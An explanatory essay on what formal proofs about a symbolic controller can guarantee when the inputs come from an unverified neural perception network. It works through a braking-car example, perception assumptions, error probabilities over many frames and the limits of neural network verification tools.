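# Neural Perception in Structured AI Systems and the Limits of End-to-End Assurance

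## Where the network sits in a hybrid system

A hybrid AI system combines a neural network with more conventional software. The network is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training on examples instead of writing instructions. The conventional part may be a set of rules, a program, an explicit model of the world, or a controller. In a common arrangement, the network turns camera images or other raw sensor data into values or symbols, and the conventional part then reasons about these and chooses an action. The network is then the system's perception module, and the rest is its symbolic core.

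Researchers also call hybrid systems neurosymbolic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any combination of machine learning with formal reasoning, and allows the symbolic part to be any computer program. It also notes that industrial AI built from separately tuned modules has no guarantee about how the whole system behaves, and that errors can spread from one module to the next.

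The symbolic core is attractive mainly because people can read it and can often prove mathematically what it will and won't do. Such proofs are much harder to get for a large trained network. It is therefore unclear whether a guarantee about the core extends to the whole system when nobody has verified the network that supplies the core's inputs.

### One frame through a braking car

A car approaching a stationary obstacle has to stop before reaching it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a benchmark almost exactly like this. Twenty times a second, a front-facing camera takes a picture, a network estimates the distance to the obstacle from it, and a controller uses the estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes. The controller in the paper is a second trained network. Replacing it with a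 short rule makes the car a simple hybrid system. The rule could apply the brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is no more than the stopping distance at the current speed plus a margin of 5 metres.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, close to the benchmark's maximum. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 400/16 = 25 metres, so the rule applies the brakes at any estimate of 30 metres or less. The camera takes a frame at a true distance of 29.5 metres. In the grayscale version of the benchmark, a frame has 32 by 32 pixels, so the network receives 1,024 brightness values. It outputs a single distance estimate, say 29.3 metres. The core compares 29.3 with 30 and commands full braking. A twentieth of a second later, the car is a metre closer and slightly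 slower, the camera takes the next frame, and the cycle repeats. The car stops about 4 metres short of the obstacle.

If the network overestimates every distance by 6.5 metres, its estimate falls to 30 metres only when the true distance is 23.5 metres. The car then brakes too late and hits the obstacle at roughly 5 metres per second. The rule has no bug, since it gives the right command for the distance it receives.

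Errors that large are not typical in the benchmark. On simulated colour frames not used in training, the networks that Akinwande and colleagues tried misjudged the distance by 0.17 to 0.38 metres on average. But an average doesn't limit the error in any single frame, and a network can also miss the obstacle altogether. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses a braking system with a rule-based core that calculates the time to collision and a warning index, then chooses no braking, light braking or maximum braking. The core does this only after an object-detection network has found the obstacle, so if the network misses it, the car does not brake at all.

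*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits systems like this into four parts: the sensor, the perception network, the controller and the dynamics, meaning the physics that turns a command into a new position and speed. The four form a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensor picks up next. If the network misreads one frame, the braking car loses a metre of its margin and the next frame may correct the error, but an error that persists from frame to frame uses up the whole margin. Persistent errors can have ordinary causes, such as darkness. For a network that guides aircraft along a taxiway, Watson and colleagues report 91.25% accuracy in estimating the aircraft's heading from bright images and 53.87% from dark ones.

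The loop also limits what engineers can learn from recordings. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares testing on recorded data to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

### Specification, proof and assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. *Closing the Loop* (2026), by the same three researchers as the benchmark study above, requires the braking car to stop before the distance reaches zero, with distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second. A car that never moves would satisfy any rule against collisions, so engineers often require a system to reach some goal as well as stay out of every unsafe state.

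A proof, or formal verification, establishes that the specification holds in every case that a mathematical model covers. Testing can't do this. As Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, tests check a finite number of inputs, whereas verification can cover infinitely many, including ones that no one has seen. Akinwande and colleagues' result on the grayscale benchmark gives an idea of what comes out. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 small cells. In 6,536 of them they proved that the car always stops in time, and in each of the other 3,464 they found at least one crash. (Some crashes are unavoidable, as when a fast car starts out very close to the obstacle.)

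For the rule-based car, one can prove, for example, that the car stops in time if its distance estimate is never more than 2 metres too long and it starts far enough away. The first condition is a perception assumption, a statement about the network's output that the proof relies on but does not establish. Akinwande and colleagues include the network in their analysis, but they still need an assumption about its input. Their proof covers images from a learned image generator that stands in for the camera, and they state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera.

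Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system will fail no more often than a stated limit. Companies may present that argument and evidence in a safety case, which Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads, together with the supporting evidence. A proof can be one piece of that evidence, alongside road tests, simulations and records of past failures. End-to-end assurance covers the whole path from the light entering the camera to the pressure on the brakes. The term is unrelated to "end-to-end network", which means a single network trained to do the entire task, from pixels to steering.

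### Four places for the network

In the braking car, the network supplies a state estimate, one or more numbers that describe the situation. The network in the aircraft-taxiing system does the same, estimating how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues describe, the core sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the first estimate minus 0.44 times the second, a formula simple enough to understand without advanced methods. An error in perception shows up as a wrong number, and engineers can at least measure how wrong it is wherever they know the true value.

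A network can also estimate whether a predicate in a logic program is true. A predicate is a statement with blanks in it, such as "image X shows the digit N". *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language in which a network supplies the probability that such a statement is true, and ordinary logical rules combine these probabilities. The logic and the network are black boxes to each other. To add two handwritten digits, the program needs a network that recognises single digits and a rule that defines addition.

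One of their examples, a small game, shows the division of labour. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network takes pictures of the coins as input and assigns a 0.9 probability of heads to the first and 0.2 to the second. With an even chance of a red ball, the player loses with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the program calculates a 0.96 chance of winning. The arithmetic is exact, but if both coins actually show tails, the true chance is 0.5, and nothing in the logic reveals the mistake.

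The network can also sit in a third, less obvious place, inside the specification. Xie and colleagues start from the requirement that a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. To check this formally, someone has to define "stop sign" in terms of pixels for every position, shape and angle, which looks hopeless. Xie and colleagues instead train a second network to recognise stop signs, and require the driving network to output "decelerate" whenever the second network outputs "yes". A computer can check that requirement, but "stop sign" now means whatever the second network responds to. If both networks miss the same faded sign, the car drives past it and the requirement still counts as met. To reduce the risk of such shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training the second network on different data and preferably with a different design. They also suggest that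 regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks as a common reference.

Finally, a network can propose hypotheses that an explicit model then scores. In *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021), neural detectors propose where the objects in a scene are, and a model of three-dimensional shapes and contacts checks how well each proposal explains the depth image. This lets the model correct some of the detectors' errors. A bad proposal gives the search a poor starting point, whereas the braking car acts directly on a bad estimate.

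Working systems are messier than any of these. The braking car most resembles an early Google design that the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of Ford's book of interviews. The vision systems in the first Google cars detected vehicles, lane markers and pedestrians and passed descriptions of them in roughly logical form to a controller, which applied rules. Google's engineers had to add new rules every day, for cases such as a girl cycling the wrong way round a roundabout. Russell thought the design would never work in the long run because the controller relied on rules. He wanted the car to look ahead and compare the consequences of possible actions.

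Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since moved much further towards learning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's large model, whose parts exchange learned numerical codes that have no set meaning to humans. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a road layout, which a separate layer can use to check planned manoeuvres. Some competitors go further and rely on single end-to-end networks. A Waymo vice president told Axios that this introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but its design shows that a company that relies heavily on learning still finds it worthwhile to keep some human-readable structure.

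### Well-founded AI and the problem of raw data

This matters beyond cars to people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve a machine whose failures are small and reversible, but Russell is concerned with future systems more powerful than people. He asks how humans could keep control over them permanently, and he wants guarantees in advance.

In his 2023 slide deck *Safe AI*, Russell judges that black-box AI, if it works at all, is unlikely to support the assurance, transparency and explainability that people require. His alternative, "well-founded AI", is built from components with exact meanings. One way to build them is with a probabilistic programming language, where a programmer writes a model of how the world produces data and a general algorithm infers the data's likely causes. The agent's properties should then follow from those of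 its components and how they fit together. Russell adds that the whole system should rest on verified software and run in a secure digital environment.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, lists well-founded AI as one of four lines of research into systems that are safe by design. Russell supports this approach with a historical argument. For most of the field's history, he writes, AI researchers broke intelligence down into parts and built each part on mathematics, much as aeronautical or nuclear engineers do, and the resulting systems were largely predictable. End-to-end training of deep networks changed that over a decade. Russell expects researchers to eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, which governments can then make mandatory.

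His statement for AI2050, a fellowship programme that funds this work, is more ambitious. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he explains that "well-founded" means understanding rigorously how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He hopes for "absolute confidence" that AI systems will keep acting in people's interests. The programme's project page, *Stuart Russell*, calls the approach an "alternative bet" to deep learning, but whether it can succeed is disputed.

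To derive an agent's properties from its components, engineers need to know what each component does. This is easy for the braking rule. For the distance network, they can usually report only that its outputs were close to the true distances on the images used to train and test it. Xie and colleagues explain why a better specification is hard to write, using stop signs as an example. If engineers could define in pixels what to look for, they could program the detector directly and would not need machine learning. The edge of the system, where raw data come in, therefore seems to need a learned component, but nobody can write down what a correct one would be.

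In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell predicted that within a decade AI would swing back towards modular systems with well-defined meanings, "with deep learning playing a crucial role in connecting to raw perceptual data". He named Waymo's car as an example. He also told Ford that deep learning "lends itself well to perception". But his testimony describes images in which a few invisibly altered pixels make a network identify whatever an attacker chooses, and his slides show doctored road signs that networks misread. The 2022 passage is a forecast about the field, not a design for a provably safe machine, so it would be unfair to read it as a claim that a guarantee still holds in full when a system relies on a perception network.

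Russell also insists in the 2022 essay that representations with a well-defined meaning need not be written by hand. They can be learned from data, as they are in science, so a learned component can have a clear meaning. Nor does a hybrid system have to trust every network with the final estimate. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023), which Russell co-authored, describes inference methods in which a proposal still goes through a weighting step, however complex the program behind it. For the braking car, someone would have to state what the network's "29.3 metres" guarantees about the road ahead, and then give grounds for believing it.

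## What a proof about the core still says when perception can err

The proof about the braking car assumes that the distance estimate is never more than 2 metres too long. If the car crashes one foggy morning because the network overestimates the distance by 6.5 metres, the crash doesn't refute the proof, which covers only cases where the estimate is within that limit. But the engineers were not justified in applying the proof to the car that morning.

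Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out this reasoning for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical. They distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee concerns a model of the system and the material engineers prepared in advance, such as training images. Engineers can establish it with a theorem prover and never go near a road. An operational guarantee concerns the real system in its real surroundings, so events can prove it false. An assumption connects the two:

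(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Suppose the model m with the prepared material x has the abstract guarantee Ĝ. If the assumption A is also true of the combination u of model, material, system and surroundings, then the real system w has the operational guarantee G in its environment e.

For the braking car, m consists of the braking rule and the equations of motion, and Ĝ is the theorem that the modelled car stops in time. A includes the conditions that the estimate is never more than 2 metres too long and that the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, which they may not do on a wet road. G is the claim people care about, that this car on this road will not hit the obstacle.

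If A is false, it doesn't follow that the car crashes. A network that overestimates every distance by 4 metres breaks the 2-metre assumption, so the proof doesn't apply, yet a car travelling at 20 metres per second still stops with less than a metre to spare.

An unverified network destroys the guarantee only if the perception assumption is false or nobody has stated one. The theorem then establishes nothing about the real car. If engineers have stated the assumption but don't know how often it holds, the guarantee is conditional, and they can look for evidence about the condition. If they can bound the probability that the assumption fails, the guarantee holds with a computed probability. In that case, Li and colleagues recommend reporting both the risk that the collected data were misleading and the risk that the system fails on a given run even if the data were sound.

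### Assumptions that papers leave out

To see what researchers assume, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label, which gave 637 labels in total. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned the model, for example whether it was a faithful simplification of the real system, and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception.

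Safety was the most common type of guarantee. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind claims about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. This is surprising, because a safe controller can still cause an accident if perception misses an obstacle. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare throughout.

These percentages are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they warn that their broadest label, for simplifications of the system, may include some assumptions about perception. They also think their search favoured papers on modelling and verification. Some authors may have left assumptions out to save space, and a paper about a controller with no camera has no reason to discuss one. Still, if a paper claims safety for a system that depends on perception but doesn't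 state what perception has to deliver, nobody can test whether a particular camera and network are good enough.

Li and colleagues cite work by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that gives a clearly stated condition for controllers that sometimes receive no measurement. The safety guarantee can require, for instance, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. This limits how closely errors may cluster, which matters a great deal for the braking car.

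### A small error rate over many frames

A natural way to turn a conditional guarantee into a probability is to estimate how often the perception assumption fails in a single frame, then extend that estimate to many frames. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell (2024), argues that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world. If that model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, they write, then behaviour proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

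For the braking car, a step is a camera frame, and the model is wrong whenever the distance estimate is more than 2 metres too long. Suppose this happens in 1 frame in 10,000, which would be a good result for a perception network. At the benchmark's 20 frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames in half an hour. The formula gives 0.9999<sup>36,000</sup>, or about 2.7%.

The 2.7% is the chance that the assumption holds in every frame of a drive, so the proof guarantees safety on only that share of drives. On the other 97.3%, the car may still be safe, but the proof doesn't show it.

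Even the 2.7% is valid only if the chance of an error in each frame is at most e, no matter what happened in earlier frames, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities. Independent frames satisfy this condition, but real frames may not. Without it, engineers can use the union bound, which holds for any pattern of errors. Under this bound, the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames. Here the sum is 36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to fall to 1 in 1,000, the network could violate the assumption in no more than 1 frame in 36 million.

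### Which errors use up the margin

Both calculations count every violation as fatal, but in a closed loop many aren't, because the car gets another chance at the next frame. If the obstacle is 50 metres away and the network estimates 53, the assumption fails. But at 20 metres per second the rule doesn't brake until the estimate falls to 30 metres, so the car does exactly what it would have done with a perfect estimate. If the estimate is much too short, the car brakes early. That may annoy the passengers or surprise the driver behind, but it doesn't cause a collision with the obstacle.

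Near the braking point, overestimates of distance add up even if they aren't consecutive. The slack, meaning the true distance minus the stopping distance, is about 5 metres when the car should start to brake. At 20 metres per second, each frame without braking reduces the slack by a metre. Under full braking it stays constant, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance fall at the same rate, so accurate frames prevent further loss but don't restore the slack already lost. Each further error removes less slack as the car slows down. A car that normally brakes gently can recover lost slack by braking harder.

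Recorded driving data also suggest that most perception errors matter little. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error in two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. They chose these thresholds themselves, though, and a recording can't show how a car would have reacted. They also found an error that looked minor in each frame but became serious over time. For 19 seconds, a tracking system reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 metres ahead. Avoiding it never required more than mild braking, but the total effect was an unnecessary speed loss of about 26 km/h.

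Common accuracy scores ignore most of these differences. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), doing better on standard measures doesn't necessarily mean doing better on measures designed around safety. But developers can train a network to avoid the errors that matter most. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues estimated how much each possible error would add to the risk of the whole closed loop, and used these estimates to train a vision system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The risk of collision was 37% lower than with a baseline system.

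### Five misses in a row

Single errors are often harmless, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability of a harmful sequence. Here, a miss is any perception error that keeps the rule from braking for the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, five misses in a row use up the whole margin if they begin when the car should start to brake. Suppose again that the network misses in 1 frame in 10,000.

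Suppose a perception system has a miss in 0.01% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of a miss in each of five given consecutive frames is 0.0001<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>, so a run of five misses would practically never occur in the lifetime of any fleet. If the overall miss rate is the same but each miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the probability is 0.0001 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is more than a million billion times higher.

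When misses are independent from frame to frame, about 97% of 36,000-frame drives contain at least one miss, but almost none contain five in a row. When misses persist, only about 30% of drives contain any miss, but about 21% contain a run of five or more. Whether such a run causes a crash depends on whether the car needs to brake at that moment. The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues counts drives without any violation, so the network with persistent misses scores much better, even though it is far more dangerous. An engineer who knows only the miss rate per frame can't tell the two networks apart.

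In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) did this type of calculation for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Ten times a second, a network checked for vehicles in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A tracker kept each vehicle on record until the network had missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, the researchers calculated that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasted 0.48 seconds, or five frames, so a crash required at least 14 misses.

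When Salay and colleagues tested the network on recorded street scenes, it missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of frames. That is 500 times the rate in the example above, and it would be alarming if a single miss could cause a crash. But assuming that misses are independent and allowing for sampling error, they calculated that a car would accumulate 14 misses in at most about 1 approach in 10,000.

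They acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption only for typical cars. If the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame as well. The cause of the error also matters, since rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a vehicle whose surface reflects laser light badly will do so for as long as it is in view. Suppose that 1 stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the network never detects. These cars alone would make dangerous approaches ten times as common as the calculated limit allows, however well the network and tracker handle all other cars.

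Long runs of misses do occur in real data. In one recording, Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle directly ahead that a well-known detection system failed to match for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames. If misses were independent, even a system that missed half of all frames would have a probability of about 10<sup>−48</sup> of missing 160 in a row, so independence is clearly the wrong model for that vehicle.

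Simulations confirm that the length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of misses. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected open-source driving software to a simulator and made the vehicle ahead disappear at random from the software's list of objects. They separately controlled how often the vehicle was visible and how long each disappearance lasted. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until it was visible about 75% of the time. Gap length had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the vehicle.

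Short gaps can still be dangerous, however. In another of their tests, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the software sometimes lost track of the person and treated the next detection as a new object. It then couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and didn't brake. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated highway driving. When the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as new once it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. The number of misses a system can tolerate thus depends partly on its core, and engineers have to work it out for each situation.

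Researchers can allow for persistent errors when they calculate a probability. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot that has to recognise hazards such as a wet floor. Because a dangerous area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, they reserve part of the total permitted risk for situations in which detection fails completely, and use a deliberately pessimistic detection rate for all other situations. This is more realistic than treating frames as independent, but someone still has to know how common situations of complete failure are, and estimating that from data raises its own problems.

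### A verified core with assumed perception

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that clearly separates what is proved from what is assumed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. This can be dangerous in the physical world, where an error can cause a crash. Hunt and colleagues wanted the program to learn from images without ever taking an unsafe action, even at the start of training.

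They added a guard, a separate component that checks each action before the system carries it out. An object-detection network first extracts the positions of the relevant objects from the image. The guard then applies a condition that comes from a computer-checked proof. If the action fails the condition, the guard replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. In their simplest example, an object heading for an obstacle may choose the acceleration a only if

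2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, B the maximum braking, T the time until the next decision, and ε an allowance for perception error. With an allowance of 2 metres, the car may continue at a constant 20 metres per second only if the obstacle is more than 28 metres away: 25 metres to stop, 1 metre travelled before the next frame, and 2 metres for the network's error. The allowance makes the car start braking further from the obstacle, and the proof covers the rest.

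Hunt and colleagues assume that, for every relevant object, the position the network extracts is always within ε of the true position. They also assume that the system starts in a safe state, that at least one safe action is always available, and that their models of the physics and the controller are correct. Under these assumptions, they prove that every state the system passes through is safe. Strictly speaking, the theorem describes the positions the network reports. It applies to the true positions only if the network's error is within ε and the guard's condition leaves enough room for that error.

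The tests covered four simple two-dimensional tasks, including keeping a set distance from a vehicle ahead and reaching a goal without touching obstacles. A standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task during training, but none with the guard. The guarded program also earned a higher reward in the vehicle-following task, 967 compared with 529 for the unguarded one, and the two did about equally well on the other tasks.

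These results show that the guard works when the perception assumption is easy to satisfy. Hunt and colleagues trained the network on artificial images made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background. The test objects had a constant size, and a cut-down network was enough for the scenes, which were much easier to perceive than a busy street.

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That is hard to accept for perception, because the error limit must hold for every relevant object in every frame. A missed object breaks this assumption, since it has no extracted position to compare with the true one. The lidar network that Salay and colleagues tested would have broken it in about 1 frame in 20. A tracker could fill in many of the missed objects, but the proof would then need a different assumption, about the tracker's output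 or about how many misses can occur close together. Elsewhere in the paper, Hunt and colleagues are more cautious, describing absolute safety with untrusted perception as "epistemologically challenging".

Several of the same researchers discuss the problem more directly in a workshop paper, *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020). They list three assumptions that fail when engineers apply the usual proofs to real autonomous systems. The first is that the system already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all obstacles to within a known error. In their example, a car may accelerate towards a stop sign only if it will still be able to stop in time. The proof takes the sign's position as given, but a real car has to find the sign in its camera images.

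Fulton and colleagues present a way of extracting such positions but acknowledge that it doesn't ensure the vision system is robust. Like Xie and colleagues with their stop signs, they see no easy way to define correct vision in general, but the control task can at least suggest properties to check. For example, objects shouldn't vanish from one moment to the next, and certain changes in lighting should make no difference. Many of these properties concern sequences of images. When they wrote the paper, the tools for verifying image networks didn't analyze how outputs change over time, and the tools that did were mainly built for models with far fewer variables than an image has pixels.

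## What can be proved about the perception network itself

The direct way to get rid of the perception assumption is to prove it. For the braking car, engineers would have to show that no image of an obstacle makes the network overestimate the distance by more than 2 metres. They would first have to define which sets of 1,024 brightness values are images of an obstacle at, say, 30 metres, which is as hard as defining a stop sign in pixels.

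For stop signs, Xie and colleagues let a second network, g, stand in for the definition. Their requirement on the driving network f is that, for every image x,

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

This largely just moves the trust from f to g. Suppose a tool has proved that, for every possible image, f decelerates whenever g outputs "yes". If f fails to decelerate for a real stop sign, g must have output "no" for the same image. So if g misses 1 in 200 stop signs, f misses at most 1 in 200, but engineers can find out g's miss rate only by testing.

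The exchange can still be worthwhile. Because g has one narrow task, a regulator could test it more thoroughly than a carmaker can test a complete driving network. A company that retrains f would only have to repeat the proof.

Xie and colleagues tried the idea on very small networks. In the test most like the stop-sign example, a network f had to name a particular digit or traffic sign whenever a second network g, trained to detect only that class, answered "yes". For handwritten digits, the tool found a violation in every case it finished. For traffic signs, in images of only 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the requirement for every network. Xie and colleagues believe these proofs were empty because g probably never recognised its sign at such a low resolution. If g always answers "no", the requirement holds whatever f does. A simple accuracy test of g would reveal this, so the proof can't replace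 testing.

Checking a requirement over every possible image includes patterns no camera would produce. When Xie and colleagues did this, the violations they found looked like random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which works well only on images similar to its training data. When they restricted the check to images the autoencoder could reproduce, the violations looked like real digits and were more useful for finding faults. But the proof then relied on another network to decide which images count as realistic.

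### Bounding a network's output by hand

Most research on verifying networks examines whether small changes to one particular image can change the network's answer. This avoids the question of what the image shows. A network f is robust at the image x\* if f(x) = f(x\*) for every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x\* by at most a small amount ε. In ordinary digital images, where each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, an ε of 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two steps. Even a small image then has far more possible variations than anyone could test.

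The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. The tool takes a range of values for each pixel and calculates the resulting range at every later stage of the network. A network with two pixels and two neurons is enough to show how this works. The neurons calculate

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and the network reports an obstacle if the score y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.45 is positive. For an image with brightness values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2. The score is 0.35, so the network reports an obstacle.

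If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. So h₁ lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and h₂ between 0.10 and 0.30. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ shows that the score is at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.15. This is still positive, so no such change can make the network stop reporting the obstacle.

If each pixel can change by 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the proof fails, even though the true minimum score in this range is 0.15. The calculated bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur in the same image: h₁ is 0.80 only if x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ is 0.40 only if x₁ is 0.7. Interval bounds are sound, meaning that they never certify a network that isn't robust, but Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* that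 they may fail to certify one that is.

Splitting the problem helps. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the lowest score is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05. If it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the lowest score is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.05. Both are positive, so the score is positive across the whole range, which the single calculation couldn't prove. The best current tools combine this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, with tighter bounds.

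### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting can take an extremely long time. Each neuron in the example has two modes, because it outputs either zero or a positive number. A network with 100 neurons that can switch between modes has up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, more than 10<sup>30</sup>. A tool can rule out most of these combinations in many practical cases, but probably not in all, because a network can encode a hard logic puzzle.

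The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this clause by calculating max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron per clause and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1. All of these neurons can output 0 at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every network exactly could therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. This makes exact verification NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

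In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems built from random 3-SAT puzzles. The puzzles have known answers, so they also show whether a verification tool makes mistakes.

### The size of network that tools can handle

The same competition gives the best evidence of what tools can do. In its main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, by proving a property or finding a violation. The track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Participants propose many of the problems and vote on which to include in the main track, and time limits are typically a few minutes or less, so the result doesn't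 mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks people use.

The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Some of the 18 questions about it concern a change to a single pixel. Two smaller networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, are a better guide to routine performance. They sort colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into 100 classes. The winner settled 80% of the questions about these two networks, with 100 seconds for each question, after the proposers had removed the easiest ones.

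The competition includes more modern designs only in small versions. Its vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Its object detector is a cut-down version of a well-known system and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In one set of problems, the networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 95% of the problems. With fewer inputs, a tool has far fewer ways to split the problem, which is also why replacing the camera with a model helps.

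Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification, though this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% a tool can also prove that no change of up to two colour steps out of 255 alters the correct answer. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, which people would barely notice, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

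Verification tools can themselves contain bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, which its makers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, gave none. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs, which would make the answers easier to check.

### Robust but wrong

The two-pixel calculation does not depend on what was in front of the camera. If the road was empty, the same calculation proves that the network reports a nonexistent obstacle in that image and in every similar one. A network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust, even though it is useless for detecting obstacles.

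Researchers partly avoid this problem by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, as in the figures of 66.0% and 35.5%. But they judge correctness by a label that a person attached to each test image. The proof extends that label only to nearly identical images, and the next frame from a moving car will almost never be that close to any image in the test set.

Robustness is difficult to prove even for very small camera movements. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera shifts by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by roughly 0.00025 degrees. Vibration alone moves a vehicle-mounted camera much more than that.

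For the braking car, the proof about the core depends on a limit on the error in the distance estimate, and establishing that limit again requires the true distance for each image. Robustness is not quite the right goal here, because the image changes a little from frame to frame as the car approaches the obstacle, and the distance estimate should change with it.

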